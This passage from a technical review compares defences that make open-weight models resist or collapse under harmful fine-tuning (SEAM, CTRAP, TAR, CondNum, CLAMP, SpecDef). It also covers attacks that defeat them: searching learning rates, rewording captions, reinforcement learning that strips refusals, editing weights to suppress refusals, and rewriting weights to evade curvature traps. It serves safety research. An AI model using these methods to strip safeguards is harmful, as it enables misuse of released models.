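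Wang and colleagues avoid the table by measuring the change in the gradient only along the directions they need. With a single weight and the loss (*w* − 3)², the gradient is −6 at *w* = 0 and −5.998 at *w* = 0.001. Dividing the difference of 0.002 by 0.001 gives 2, which is the curvature. SEAM does the same with all the weights at once. The defender computes both gradients, shifts the weights by a tiny amount ε, computes the gradients again and combines the differences:

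(1/ε) × [ (*g*ₐ(θ + εδₐ) − *g*ₐ(θ)) / |*g*ₐ| + (*g*_b(θ + εδ_b) − *g*_b(θ)) / |*g*_b| ]

The direction δₐ is the part of the unit-length benign gradient that is perpendicular to the harmful gradient. δ_b is the same with the two gradients swapped. Moving along these directions turns the gradients relative to each other.

Wang and colleagues proved that the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, as long as the curvature doesn't change too abruptly nearby. But if ε is too small, the differences being measured are lost to rounding. They chose 0.001, because values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before release or weakened the trap. Even with this shortcut, adding the trap made training take about three times as long.

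### How SEAM's models behaved under attack

Most of the experiments used Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion weights. SEAM barely affected the model's performance before any attack. Its average zero-shot score (without further training) on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 51.6% to 50.8%. Harmless fine-tuning on four other tasks also worked about as well as it did without SEAM.

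The standard attacker then fine-tuned the model for 250 steps with AdamW, on 1,000 BeaverTails examples that the defender had not used. A classifier scored how harmful the model's answers were. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: zero-shot score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
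| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

In the published samples, the model still refused in full sentences after an attack at a learning rate of 0.00005. After one at 0.0001, it produced only strings of small words and punctuation, and a zero-shot score of about 25% is close to guessing. SEAM therefore makes the model resist gentle attacks and collapse under strong ones.

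Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness was above 10% while its zero-shot score stayed above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison on Llama2-7b met both conditions, even though the attacks also varied in optimizer, number of examples and whether they used full fine-tuning or LoRA. Two LoRA attacks left harmfulness at 5.1% and 6.4% and the zero-shot score near 48%, so the model resisted them without collapsing.

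In some of the paper's other tests, the model did meet the paper's own criterion for being compromised. In a test of unseen domains, the defender trained on the first seven of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories and the attacker used only the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the model ended with 11.7% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 49.7%. At the higher rates, harmfulness was 1.5% or less. Two newer models were also compromised. Llama3.2-3b reached 17.5% harmfulness with a zero-shot score of 40.4% at a learning rate of 0.0001, and Llama3.1-8b reached 12.6% harmfulness with a score of 35.5% at 0.00005.

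These failures are narrow. In the same three attacks, the undefended models ended at 27.1%, 77.4% and 78.0% harmfulness. But there can evidently be a gap between the attacks a model resists and those that make it collapse, and the gap was at a different learning rate in each case. An attacker can try many more learning rates than the five that Wang and colleagues tried per model.

The cosine term seems to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues removed it, attacks hardly affected the zero-shot score. When they kept it but lowered β from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 succeeded, with 67.5% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 47.3%. The choice of ordinary examples mattered less, and mathematics problems worked in place of Alpaca.

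Training a collapsed model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes to repair it gave a best zero-shot score of 25.8%. The damage is therefore hard to undo, though the attacker still has the original download.

### CTRAP and one simulated step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned to model collapse in *CTRAP* because unlearning, which is training meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model, had failed in their tests. When they fine-tuned two unlearned models on harmful data, the defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models' losses were close to those of an undefended model. They concluded that a model with its general abilities intact can quickly relearn whatever the defender removed, and that a defence should therefore remove those abilities.

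In their method, collapse means giving the same fixed word, such as "error", whatever the input. The collapse loss is

the average of −log *p*(fixed word | text so far)

over ordinary conversations. If the model gives the fixed word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives it a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. A low value therefore means a thoroughly collapsed model.

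The released model obviously shouldn't behave like this, so the defender applies the collapse loss only to the weights an attacker would have after one step. The training objective is

ordinary training loss at θ + λ × collapse loss at (θ − α × harmful gradient at θ)

The expression in the last brackets is the whole simulated attacker. In the one-weight example, where the gradient is −6 at *w* = 0, a step of size α = 0.1 moves the weight to *w* = 0.6. The defender would look for a model that works normally at *w* = 0 but is closer to repeating "error" at *w* = 0.6.

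SEAM and CTRAP both use the harmful gradient at the released weights. SEAM makes a step along that gradient raise the loss on ordinary text, however that happens, while CTRAP makes the step lead to one particular kind of broken model.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. The attacker can only upload data, and the company chooses everything else. In the tests, fine-tuning used LoRA and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 for 20 passes through the data. An attacker who can only upload data is much weaker than one who has the weights, so the results may not hold for open-weight models.

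The defence worked well in that setting. After an attack with 500 harmful examples, 65.5% of responses from an undefended version of Google's Gemma2-9B were harmful, compared with 11.3% from the defended version. Across three models and two types of attack, the averages were 25.1% without the defence and 4.0% with it. Harmless fine-tuning gave nearly the same accuracy as before. The defence made the initial training take about 2.9 times as long. Yi and colleagues measured harmfulness and the collapse loss but did not run standard ability tests on the attacked models, so how much those models could still do is less clear than with SEAM.

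How well the defence worked depended on the size of the simulated step, α. After a small attack on Llama2-7B, harmfulness was 2.2% with α = 0.1, but 12.2% with α = 0.01 and 10.8% with α = 0.5. Yi and colleagues think a step that is much too small or too large imitates real fine-tuning poorly. They kept α = 0.1 in their other tests, and it worked on all three models.

CTRAP was less sensitive to the attacker's choice of data. When the attacker used a different set of 100 harmful examples, harmfulness averaged only 2.1%. The gradient from this set had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the gradient from the defender's harmful data, compared with 0.01 for a harmless task, judging whether film reviews are positive. Different harmful examples apparently push the weights in similar directions, which would explain why a trap built with one set can work against another.

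### Spurious answers and reinforcement learning

In self-degraded defence (SDD), as Yi and colleagues describe it, the defender uses training data that teaches the model to answer harmful instructions with irrelevant, harmless text. This is meant to make the model stop giving good answers if an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful data. In this description, the harmful instructions are the only stand-in for the attacker.

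All the attackers so far have trained a model to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. An attacker could rate harmful answers highly without having any to start with. Wang and colleagues cite TokenBuncher as a self-destructing defence against such attacks. In SEAM, *g*ₐ is the gradient of one particular objective, and reinforcement learning, which uses a different one, needed its own defence.

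### Immunizing image models

IMMA, an early immunization method for text-to-image models, resembles MLAC. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the defender first simulates the attack by using gradient descent to lower the loss on the harmful task. The defender then changes the starting weights so that the simulated attack ends with a higher loss, while protecting the permitted task.

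Zheng and colleagues wanted a more exact account of what makes a model hard to fine-tune, and based their method, CondNum, on the curvature of the loss. In a model with many weights, the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all the others. Suppose the loss for two weights, *a* and *b*, is ½(100*a*² + *b*²). With a learning rate above 0.02, *a* moves farther from its best value at every step. At 0.01, *a* reaches its best value in one step, but *b* covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 69 steps to get halfway.

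The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, which is 100 in this example. For a suitably simple loss, each step of gradient descent is guaranteed to multiply the squared distance from the best weights by no more than

1 − 1/condition number

so a high condition number means slow training. CondNum raises it for the harmful task and lowers it for the permitted one.

The simulated attacker here uses linear probing, which keeps the released model fixed and trains only a new final layer on its image representations. The condition number then depends on the attacker's images and how the model represents them, but not on the labels. A defender can compute it without the harmful labels or any simulated training.

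This doesn't work if the data for the two tasks vary most and least along the same directions, because no representation can then make one task slow to learn and the other fast. In a test on house prices with a linear model, Zheng and colleagues raised the harmful task's condition number about 19-fold and cut the permitted task's to about 5% of its original value.

The mathematical guarantees cover only linear models, and only one of the two adjustments at a time. The effect was weaker in larger image-recognition networks. When the harmful task was recognising makes of car, that task's condition number rose 2.4-fold in one network and 7.9-fold in another. The first network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the second's rose by about one percentage point.

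*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* objects to methods based on the condition number because high curvature at the released weights may not protect a model for long, since the attacker's fine-tuning changes those weights. The paper describes a trap, apparently the method called CLAMP, that is meant to keep the attacker's weights at a point where the harmful loss is still high. The training objective limits how far several steps of harmful fine-tuning can lower that loss. On several models and datasets, the trap resisted fine-tuning more than curvature alone did, by a measure the paper introduces, and preserved accuracy on the original task.

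### What the methods assume about the attacker

The methods fill in the four parts of the simulated attacker as follows.

| Method | Data | Starting weights | Update rule | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Labelled examples of one known task | Released weights with a new output layer | Up to 16 steps of ordinary fine-tuning | Predict the harmful label |
| TAR (biosecurity) | Text on the subject, sometimes after harmless text | Released weights, all trainable | 64 AdamW steps at two learning rates | Predict the next word |
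| SEAM | 4,000 harmful questions and answers | Released weights, all trainable | Direction of one plain gradient step | Imitate harmful answers |
| CTRAP | 5,000 harmful questions and answers | Released weights | One plain gradient step of a chosen size | Imitate harmful answers |
| SDD | Harmful instructions | Released weights | Fine-tuning, not simulated | Imitate harmful answers |
| TokenBuncher | Answers the model writes itself | Released weights | Reinforcement learning | Earn a high rating for harmful answers |
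| IMMA | Examples of a harmful concept | Released weights | Gradient descent | Lower the harmful loss |
| CondNum | Images from the harmful task | Released model kept fixed, with a new final layer | Gradient descent on the final layer | Lower the squared error |
| CLAMP | Examples of the harmful task | Released weights | Several fine-tuning steps | Lower the harmful loss |

In every method in the table, the attacker starts from the weights exactly as released. The update rules vary more, but nearly all follow only a gradient of the harmful loss.

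The common assumption can be written in the same way as the one behind self-checking code. Let U(θ; X, L) be the model that results when the simulated attacker starts from weights θ and applies update rule U with data X and objective L. Let V be the value of a model to the attacker. The defender chooses θ so that V(U(θ; X, L)) is low. The real attacker may change any of the four parts, marked here with a prime, so the defence needs

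V(U′(θ′; X′, L′)) ≈ V(U(θ; X, L))

or at least a value on the left that is not much higher.

D(x) = I(x) holds exactly on an ordinary machine, but the attacker simulated in training only has to resemble the real one loosely. The defences have survived some large mismatches: MLAC was trained against 16 steps of fine-tuning and tested against 1,000, and CTRAP was tested on unfamiliar harmful data. An attacker therefore needs a difference that matters to the particular trap, and the published tests cover only some of the possible differences.

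Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against several attackers who knew about the trap, but left to future research "attacks that optimize for specific harmful tasks while preserving model capabilities". Such an attacker changes L to include the benign loss as well as the harmful one. In the two-weight example, this attacker can reduce both losses by lowering the second weight alone, because both gradients are positive in that weight. To a first approximation, some direction that reduces both losses exists whenever the two gradients are not exactly opposed.

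## Fine-tuning with different data, settings or objectives

People who fine-tune models choose their own data and learning rate and usually try more than one setting, so real attackers will nearly always differ from the simulated one. Several evaluations have measured how much these differences matter.

### Varying one part of the attacker

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They used the published versions of IMMA, CLAMP, CondNum and MIMA, which immunizes an image generator against several concepts at once. They then changed the attacker's harmful data, training settings or starting weights, one at a time.

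In most of the experiments, the attacker fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion on 20 pictures to make it imitate an artist. The measure is the similarity gap ratio, which compares the result with the same attack on a model without immunization:

similarity gap ratio = 100 × (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

U₀ is how closely the attacked model's pictures resemble the artist's style when the model was not immunized, and U₁ is the same for the immunized model. If the similarity is 0.60 without immunization and 0.48 with it, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 0 means no protection, and a negative ratio means the immunized model was easier to attack.

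Averaged over five artists, or over four groups of artists for MIMA, the ratios were:

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Pictures from another source | 13.3 | 21.3 | not tested |
| Wording of the captions | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| Learning rate three times as high | 6.8 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | 3.5 | 9.2 | −5.3 |

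MIMA's average fell from 20.77 to −5.30 at the highest learning rate. A ratio can fall because the attack works better on the immunized model or worse on the unprotected one, so Li and colleagues also reported each model's similarity separately. With IMMA and CLAMP, the higher rates changed the unprotected model's similarity by at most 0.024 and raised the immunized model's by between 0.038 and 0.209. With MIMA, the unprotected model got slightly worse at the highest rate, but the immunized model improved by much more and overtook it for every artist.

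Higher learning rates can undo immunization. They move the weights farther from where the defender released them, which Li and colleagues suggest may take the weights out of the region where the immunization works. In SEAM, higher learning rates instead triggered the defence by making the model collapse.

The new captions had their effect because the defence depended largely on the artist's name. The original attacker labels each picture with that name, but an attacker can describe the style instead, as the new captions did. Li and colleagues examined how immunization had changed the parts of the model that connect text to pictures, and found that it amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, but other artists' names by only 11 to 15.

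When Li and colleagues combined several changes to the data, IMMA's average ratio fell to 6.2, and for one artist it was −1.5. The attacker's pictures in this test also had small alterations calculated from the immunized model's gradients. Random alterations of the same size reduced the ratio less, but still reduced it for every artist.

### Other optimizers and other data

CondNum's high condition number slows down plain gradient descent. In the earlier example with the loss ½(100*a*² + *b*²), *b* converges slowly only because it shares a learning rate with *a*. An optimizer that gave *b* a learning rate of 1 would bring it to its best value in a single step. Adam's separate step sizes help in the same way, though less effectively.

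When Li and colleagues switched the attacker to Adam, CondNum's ratio fell on all four image-recognition tasks, including from 35.6 to 10.1 on one set of car photographs, from 21.0 to 4.5 on another and from 5.6 to 0.9 on flowers. For IMMA and CLAMP, they also let the attacker train larger LoRA matrices. The ratio fell again, in one case from 23.6 to 13.2.

The mismatch can also come from the defender's data. A company that wants to block a harmful task may have a list of its categories but no real examples. Li and colleagues simulated this by immunizing with CondNum on computer-generated pictures and attacking with real ones. The ratio fell from 35.6 to 6.5 on the car photographs, and it was −5.0 on flowers.

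They also tried CLAMP on three small language models with 1.5 to 2.6 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 238 harmful requests and answers, and two automatic judges then rated its answers to 358 other requests. After the ordinary attack, between 0.6% and 4.8% of the answers were harmful. After an attack with requests adapted to the immunized model, between 60% and 82% were harmful.

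The unprotected models also changed a great deal, so this is less clearly a total failure of the defence than it looks. For one of the three, the ordinary attack made 1.2% of the immunized model's answers harmful, and the similarity gap ratio (now based on the share of harmful answers) was 79.6. This implies that the attack produced only about 6% harmful answers without immunization. With the adapted data, the two models reached 59.8% and 57.8%. The ordinary attack was therefore weak, and CLAMP's large relative advantage disappeared once the attack was strong.

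Li and colleagues conclude that existing immunization cannot reliably protect released models. That seems right for the four methods they tested. Even against the attacker the defender anticipated, IMMA's average ratio was only 20, so the attacker still got about four fifths of the usual similarity. But all four methods are resistance defences. The study did not test SEAM or CTRAP, where an attacker who changes settings has to avoid a collapse as well as make progress.

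### Defenders who expect the change

A defender can simulate a wider range of attackers. Li and colleagues gave IMMA's defender five different captions for each artist instead of one. The average ratio against the reworded captions was 8.8 with five captions, compared with 9.1 with one. All five captions contained the artist's name, so the defender still had not prepared for captions that omit it.

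In the learning-rate test, the defender simulated an attacker with three times the original learning rate, and the real attacker then used that rate. IMMA averaged 6.0 and CLAMP 14.7, both somewhat worse than when the defender had not prepared at all. This suggests that the higher rate is partly a stronger attack, and that a closer match between simulation and reality would not be enough.

Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with TAR. Adding one kind of data to the simulation stopped the attacks that used that data. Preparing for a particular weakness can evidently help, at least when the defender has identified it correctly.

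In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned two defences specifically against a weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. On Qwen3-8B, tuning one of the defences, Booster, cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains on other models were smaller. After the full-strength attack, models with any version of either defence still scored 0.82 or higher.

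### Searching for a setting that works

Doubts about how researchers test these defences date back to at least 2024, when Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Wang and colleagues cite that paper, among others, for the weakness in earlier defences that SEAM was meant to address.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, carried out a simple version of such a test on ten earlier defences. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to restore its knowledge of biosecurity at five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. They counted the training steps until the model answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. Four of the five rates, for two of the better-known defences, gave these results:

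| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times as high | 10 times as high | 30 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A test at only the lowest rate would have made both defences look excellent. TAR's score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. At the highest rate, all ten defences failed after an average of 126 steps or fewer. Rosati and colleagues counted a collapsed model as a success for the defender, and flagged any attack that more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They flagged none of these attacks, so the model kept its general ability when the earlier defences failed.

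The highest learning rate in this test lies between the two that Tamirisa and colleagues had simulated, so an unfamiliar learning rate alone doesn't explain TAR's failure. The model and the attacker's data were also different, and Rosati and colleagues may have trained their copy of TAR differently, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. TAR still slowed the attack from 10 steps to 66, but a step takes seconds, so the delay gives little protection.

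Rosati and colleagues also changed the update rule. Optimizers that adjust their steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature undid the earlier defences very easily.

Hossain and colleagues automated the search for attack settings. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. They ran nine attacks on each model, eight of which changed the model's weights. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

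Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, a style of prompt that gets models to ignore their safety training. But that attack's average score of 0.84 was barely higher than the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning or the 0.81 for LoRA. An attacker who searches through settings apparently doesn't need an unusual method. In a smaller trial, LoRA raised the scores of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, to 0.86 and 0.93.

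The limit on lost ability makes this a good test for defences that are supposed to break the model. Without that limit, the search would sometimes have chosen a badly damaged model. Qwen3-8B, which had no defence, dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test when the search optimised only for harmfulness. Attackers therefore have a reason to check that a model still works, whether or not it has such a defence.

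Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences into three models themselves. One was SDD, which is meant to make a model's answers useless after harmful fine-tuning. On two of the models, the SDD version's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, and its general ability was intact. The search had found settings that did not cause the expected degradation. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The published TAR model did 0.12 better in the worst case, but before any attack it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original.

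Part of the problem is who does the testing. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' observation that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred. This gap can arise even when designers are careful, because they know which attacks they built the defence for, and outsiders have no reason to limit themselves to similar ones.

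### Training for harm and ability together

An attacker can also change the goal of the training and try to keep the general ability that SEAM's trap would destroy.

Let *u* be the harmful gradient scaled to length 1, *v* the benign gradient scaled in the same way, and *c* the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the attacker takes a small step in the direction −(*u* + *v*). To a first approximation, the harmful loss changes in proportion to

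*u* · −(*u* + *v*) = −(1 + *c*)

and the benign loss changes in proportion to

*v* · −(*u* + *v*) = −(1 + *c*)

Both are negative unless *c* is exactly −1, so some direction lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed. In that case, *u* and *v* cancel out, and any step that lowers one loss raises the other.

In the two-weight example, with a harmful gradient of (−1, 0.2) and a benign one of (0.9, 0.3), the attacker can lower the second weight alone. A step of (0, −0.1) gives

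harmful loss: 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02

benign loss: 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03

The attacker avoids the damage but lowers the harmful loss more slowly. A step of about the same length straight down the harmful gradient lowered it by 0.104, roughly five times as much as the step that avoids the damage.

In general, a step that treats the two gradients equally lowers each loss at

√((1 + *c*) / 2)

times the fastest possible rate. With the example's cosine of −0.87, that is about 26%. With a cosine of −0.99, it is 7%. A defender who pushes the gradients closer to exact opposition makes the escape slower and slower, but doesn't close it.

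It is uncertain how close SEAM comes to making harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues plotted the two kinds of gradient from several layers and found angles of more than 90 degrees between them. But the plots were two-dimensional projections of gradients with millions of entries, and they left out the direction in which the gradients varied most, so they don't establish the angle between the full gradients. An angle of more than 90 degrees can also still be far from the 180 that would rule out a shared direction.

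The argument is seriously limited because it covers only one small step. Both gradients change as the weights move, and the attacker may soon reach a point where they really are opposed, so that any further progress towards harm reduces the model's ability. SEAM would still work against this attacker if every gradual route reached such a point while the harmful loss was still high.

Weights that do well on both harmful and general tasks certainly exist, since harmful fine-tuning hardly lowered the undefended Llama2-7b's zero-shot score. Experiments are needed to find out whether small steps can reach such weights from the ones SEAM releases.

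### The attacks that SEAM survived

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who also trains for general ability, adding the loss on ordinary instructions to the attacker's objective with increasing weight. At the heaviest weight they tried, SEAM's model ended with 9.4% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 44.6%, compared with 65.7% and 52.9% for the undefended model. This is the best evidence so far that the shared direction is hard to use in practice.

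The trend is less reassuring, because SEAM's model became somewhat more harmful and kept slightly more of its ability as the weight on ordinary instructions went up, as the two-gradient argument would predict. Without the added loss, it had ended at 3.1% harmfulness and a zero-shot score of 42.7%. The undefended model became less harmful as the weight increased. At the highest weight tested, the harmfulness of SEAM's model was just under the 10% at which Wang and colleagues would have called it compromised, and ordinary instructions still counted for much less than harmful ones.

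Their other tests of this kind came out as follows:

| What the attacker did | SEAM's model afterwards |
|---|---|
| Mixed harmful examples into ordinary data | At most 9.5% harmful, with a zero-shot score of 50.8% |
| Added random noise to the gradients of a strong attack | Collapsed, as it did without the noise |
| Tried to reverse SEAM's cosine term | Resisted at low learning rates and collapsed at high ones |
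| Left the middle layers unchanged | At most 6.7% harmful; collapsed at the highest learning rate |
| Trained very slowly for up to 50,000 steps | At most 9.9% harmful before it collapsed |

With mixed data, the model kept all of its general ability, so it resisted without triggering the trap. An undefended model reached 76.6% harmfulness on the same mixture. The noise test suggests that the trap doesn't depend on the attacker following one exact direction. But random noise in billions of dimensions rarely points along the few directions that would help the attacker, so the test has little bearing on an attacker who looks for them.

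The results just below 10% come from quite different attacks, and several would have counted as failures under a slightly lower threshold. Still, undefended models under comparable attacks usually end between 65% and 80%. SEAM's clear breaches of its own criterion came from changes to the harmful subject, the learning rate and the underlying model, not from changes to the objective.

One attack in the paper did defeat SEAM by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, without any fine-tuning. It worked on 98% of requests to SEAM's model and 99% of requests to the undefended one. The attacker never follows a harmful gradient, so the trap isn't triggered. Extra training on more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. This attack can only release abilities the model already has, whereas fine-tuning can also add new ones.

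Wang and colleagues ran the combined objective only with fairly small weights on general ability, and report it for one model and one basic attack. If the shared direction allows only a quarter or a tenth of the normal progress per step, a run of ordinary length may end before that progress shows. The attacker also used a plain weighted sum of the two losses, which can keep following the harmful gradient into the trap when the benign term is small. All these results come from SEAM's designers. None of the tests by Li, Rosati or Hossain and their colleagues included SEAM or CTRAP.

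### Rewards instead of examples

SEAM, CTRAP and TAR all simulate an attacker who trains the model to reproduce given text. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's own answers instead. In a simple version, the weights move along

the average of (score − average score) × gradient of log *p*(answer)

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request four times and refuses in the first three. The scoring rule gives each refusal 0 and the fourth response 1, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the fourth response more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each refusal less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all four responses are refusals, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

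The resulting gradient depends on what the model itself tends to write, and it may not point the same way as the gradient from a fixed set of harmful answers. A trap built around the fixed answers may therefore miss an attacker who trains on the model's own outputs. However, if the model almost always refuses, this attacker has very little to reinforce at the start.

In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning was more effective than training on examples at producing harmful models, so they designed their defence against it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released the model, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its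 scores on general benchmarks.

OpenAI's researchers then went beyond removing refusals and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using data from those fields and tools such as a web browser. Its scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned more. In cybersecurity, they briefly tried training on examples instead and found that it had little effect. Testing a defence only against training on examples would therefore miss the method they chose for a worst-case attack.

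The gpt-oss result shows that a skilled attacker can raise harmful ability and preserve general ability in the same run, the combination SEAM is supposed to prevent. It is not direct evidence about traps, because gpt-oss had no collapse defence. Wang and colleagues did not test SEAM against reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues also assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Few people who want to misuse a model have those resources, but one who does could publish the modified model for everyone else to use.

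### How general these attacks are

The memory split defeated every checksum because every checksum has to read the code. No single change of data or learning rate defeats every model defence. A higher learning rate weakens IMMA but makes SEAM collapse, and leaving out an artist's name works only on a defence that relies on the name. An attacker can, however, use the same search on different models. A program can try settings without any knowledge of the defence, as Hossain and colleagues' program did, and discard the copies that break.

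The search is fairly cheap. An attacker has to fine-tune the model anyway, so the defence adds only the cost of the failed attempts. At Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars per attack, 40 attempts would cost several hundred to a few thousand dollars. But the attacker has to repeat the search for each new model, whereas the code for the memory split worked unchanged on the next program.

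The models that Hossain and colleagues' search produced kept at least 90% of their score on the knowledge test, so they were nearly as useful to an attacker as a cracked program is to its user. No published fine-tuning attack described here has produced a model like that from SEAM's Llama2-7b. The Llama3.2-3b model that did pass the paper's threshold had lost about a fifth of its zero-shot score.

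Training for harm and general ability together is the better candidate for a generic attack on collapse defences, because they all rely on the model losing general ability as it becomes more harmful. SEAM and CTRAP create this link along the harmful gradient, but the attacker can move in any other direction. The attacker could use the same objective without knowing which trap the model contains. It would help little against a resistance defence, which makes any progress towards harm difficult, and the one published trial against SEAM failed.

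## Rewriting the weights without changing the function

Different weights can compute the same function. If one layer of a network multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, the network multiplies by 6, and so does a network whose layers multiply by 60 and 0.1. Anyone who downloads a model can rewrite its weights this way, or add layers that cancel out, and get a model that gives the same answers but responds differently to training. Every defence described so far simulates an attacker who starts from the weights exactly as released, an assumption that fails if the attacker rewrites them first.

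Rewriting the weights without changing the function is the closest parallel to the memory split. On a split machine, the guards kept reading the original code while the processor executed different code. Similarly, a rewritten model produces the same outputs as the original, but the attacker's optimizer gets different gradients and curvature. The defender shaped the loss around one setting of the weights, and the attacker trains from another, so a safeguard that depends on that shape may no longer work.

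### The same function with a different curvature

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, *a* = 1000 and *b* = 0.001, and should output 1 when its input is 1. Its output is *ab* = 1, so with a loss of ½(*ab* − 1)² it is already at a minimum. The output changes at a rate of *b* as *a* changes, and at a rate of *a* as *b* changes. At the minimum, the largest curvature is the sum of the squares of these two rates:

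*a*² + *b*² = 1,000,000 + 0.000001 ≈ 1,000,000

The curvature is so high because the output is extremely sensitive to *b*. Raising *b* by 0.001 doubles the output, while raising *a* by 0.001 barely changes it. Near a minimum, gradient descent fails to converge if the learning rate is above 2 divided by the largest curvature. That limit is 0.000002 here.

Now replace the two layers with six, with weights of 10, 10, 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is still 1. The output changes with each weight at a rate equal to the product of the other five, which is 0.1 for each 10 and 10 for each 0.1. The curvature is therefore

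3 × 0.1² + 3 × 10² ≈ 300

and the largest stable learning rate is about 0.0067, more than 3,000 times as high as before. A defender could release the two-layer version to make training difficult, and an attacker could switch to the six-layer version to make it easy again.

### Making every learning rate fail

Rosati and colleagues worked out both moves for real networks. They began with standard results on how many steps training needs. Let *L* be an upper limit on the curvature, *D* the distance from the starting weights to a solution, and ε the size to which the gradient has to shrink. Plain gradient descent is then guaranteed to get there in about

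(*L* × *D*)² / ε²

steps. On suitably simple losses, the best possible method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows with the square root of *L*. If the curvature quadruples, the guaranteed number of steps rises 16-fold for plain gradient descent and doubles for the best method. It rises in both cases, so a defender who controls *L* can slow down either.

They settled on changing the curvature after considering two other ways to slow an attacker. One was to trap training at a point where the harmful loss is high but every small step raises it further. Such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and the randomness in ordinary training can carry the attacker out of them. The other was to increase *D*, but a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

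Higher curvature lowers the maximum usable learning rate. Many language models also learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the defender pushes the maximum below that level, no learning rate can train the model.

To raise the curvature of a large model, a defender can use the singular values of its weight matrices. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. Rosati and colleagues proved that the largest curvature of a deep network is at least

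σ(*A*) × σ(*B*) × σ(*C*) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

where σ(*B*) is the largest singular value of one weight matrix. σ(*A*) and σ(*C*) are singular values of matrices that describe the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up. If they are at right angles, the product is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. In small three-layer networks, raising the middle layer's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from 1.5 to 580 on average, while the bound guaranteed 309.

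SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number α and inserts an extra layer beside each matrix to cancel the change. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. With α = 1,000, the new matrix stretches them by 3,000 and 1, and the extra layer shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000, so together they do what the old matrix did. Changing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. Even with α at one billion, Llama-3.1-8B's scores on standard tests changed by at most one percentage point.

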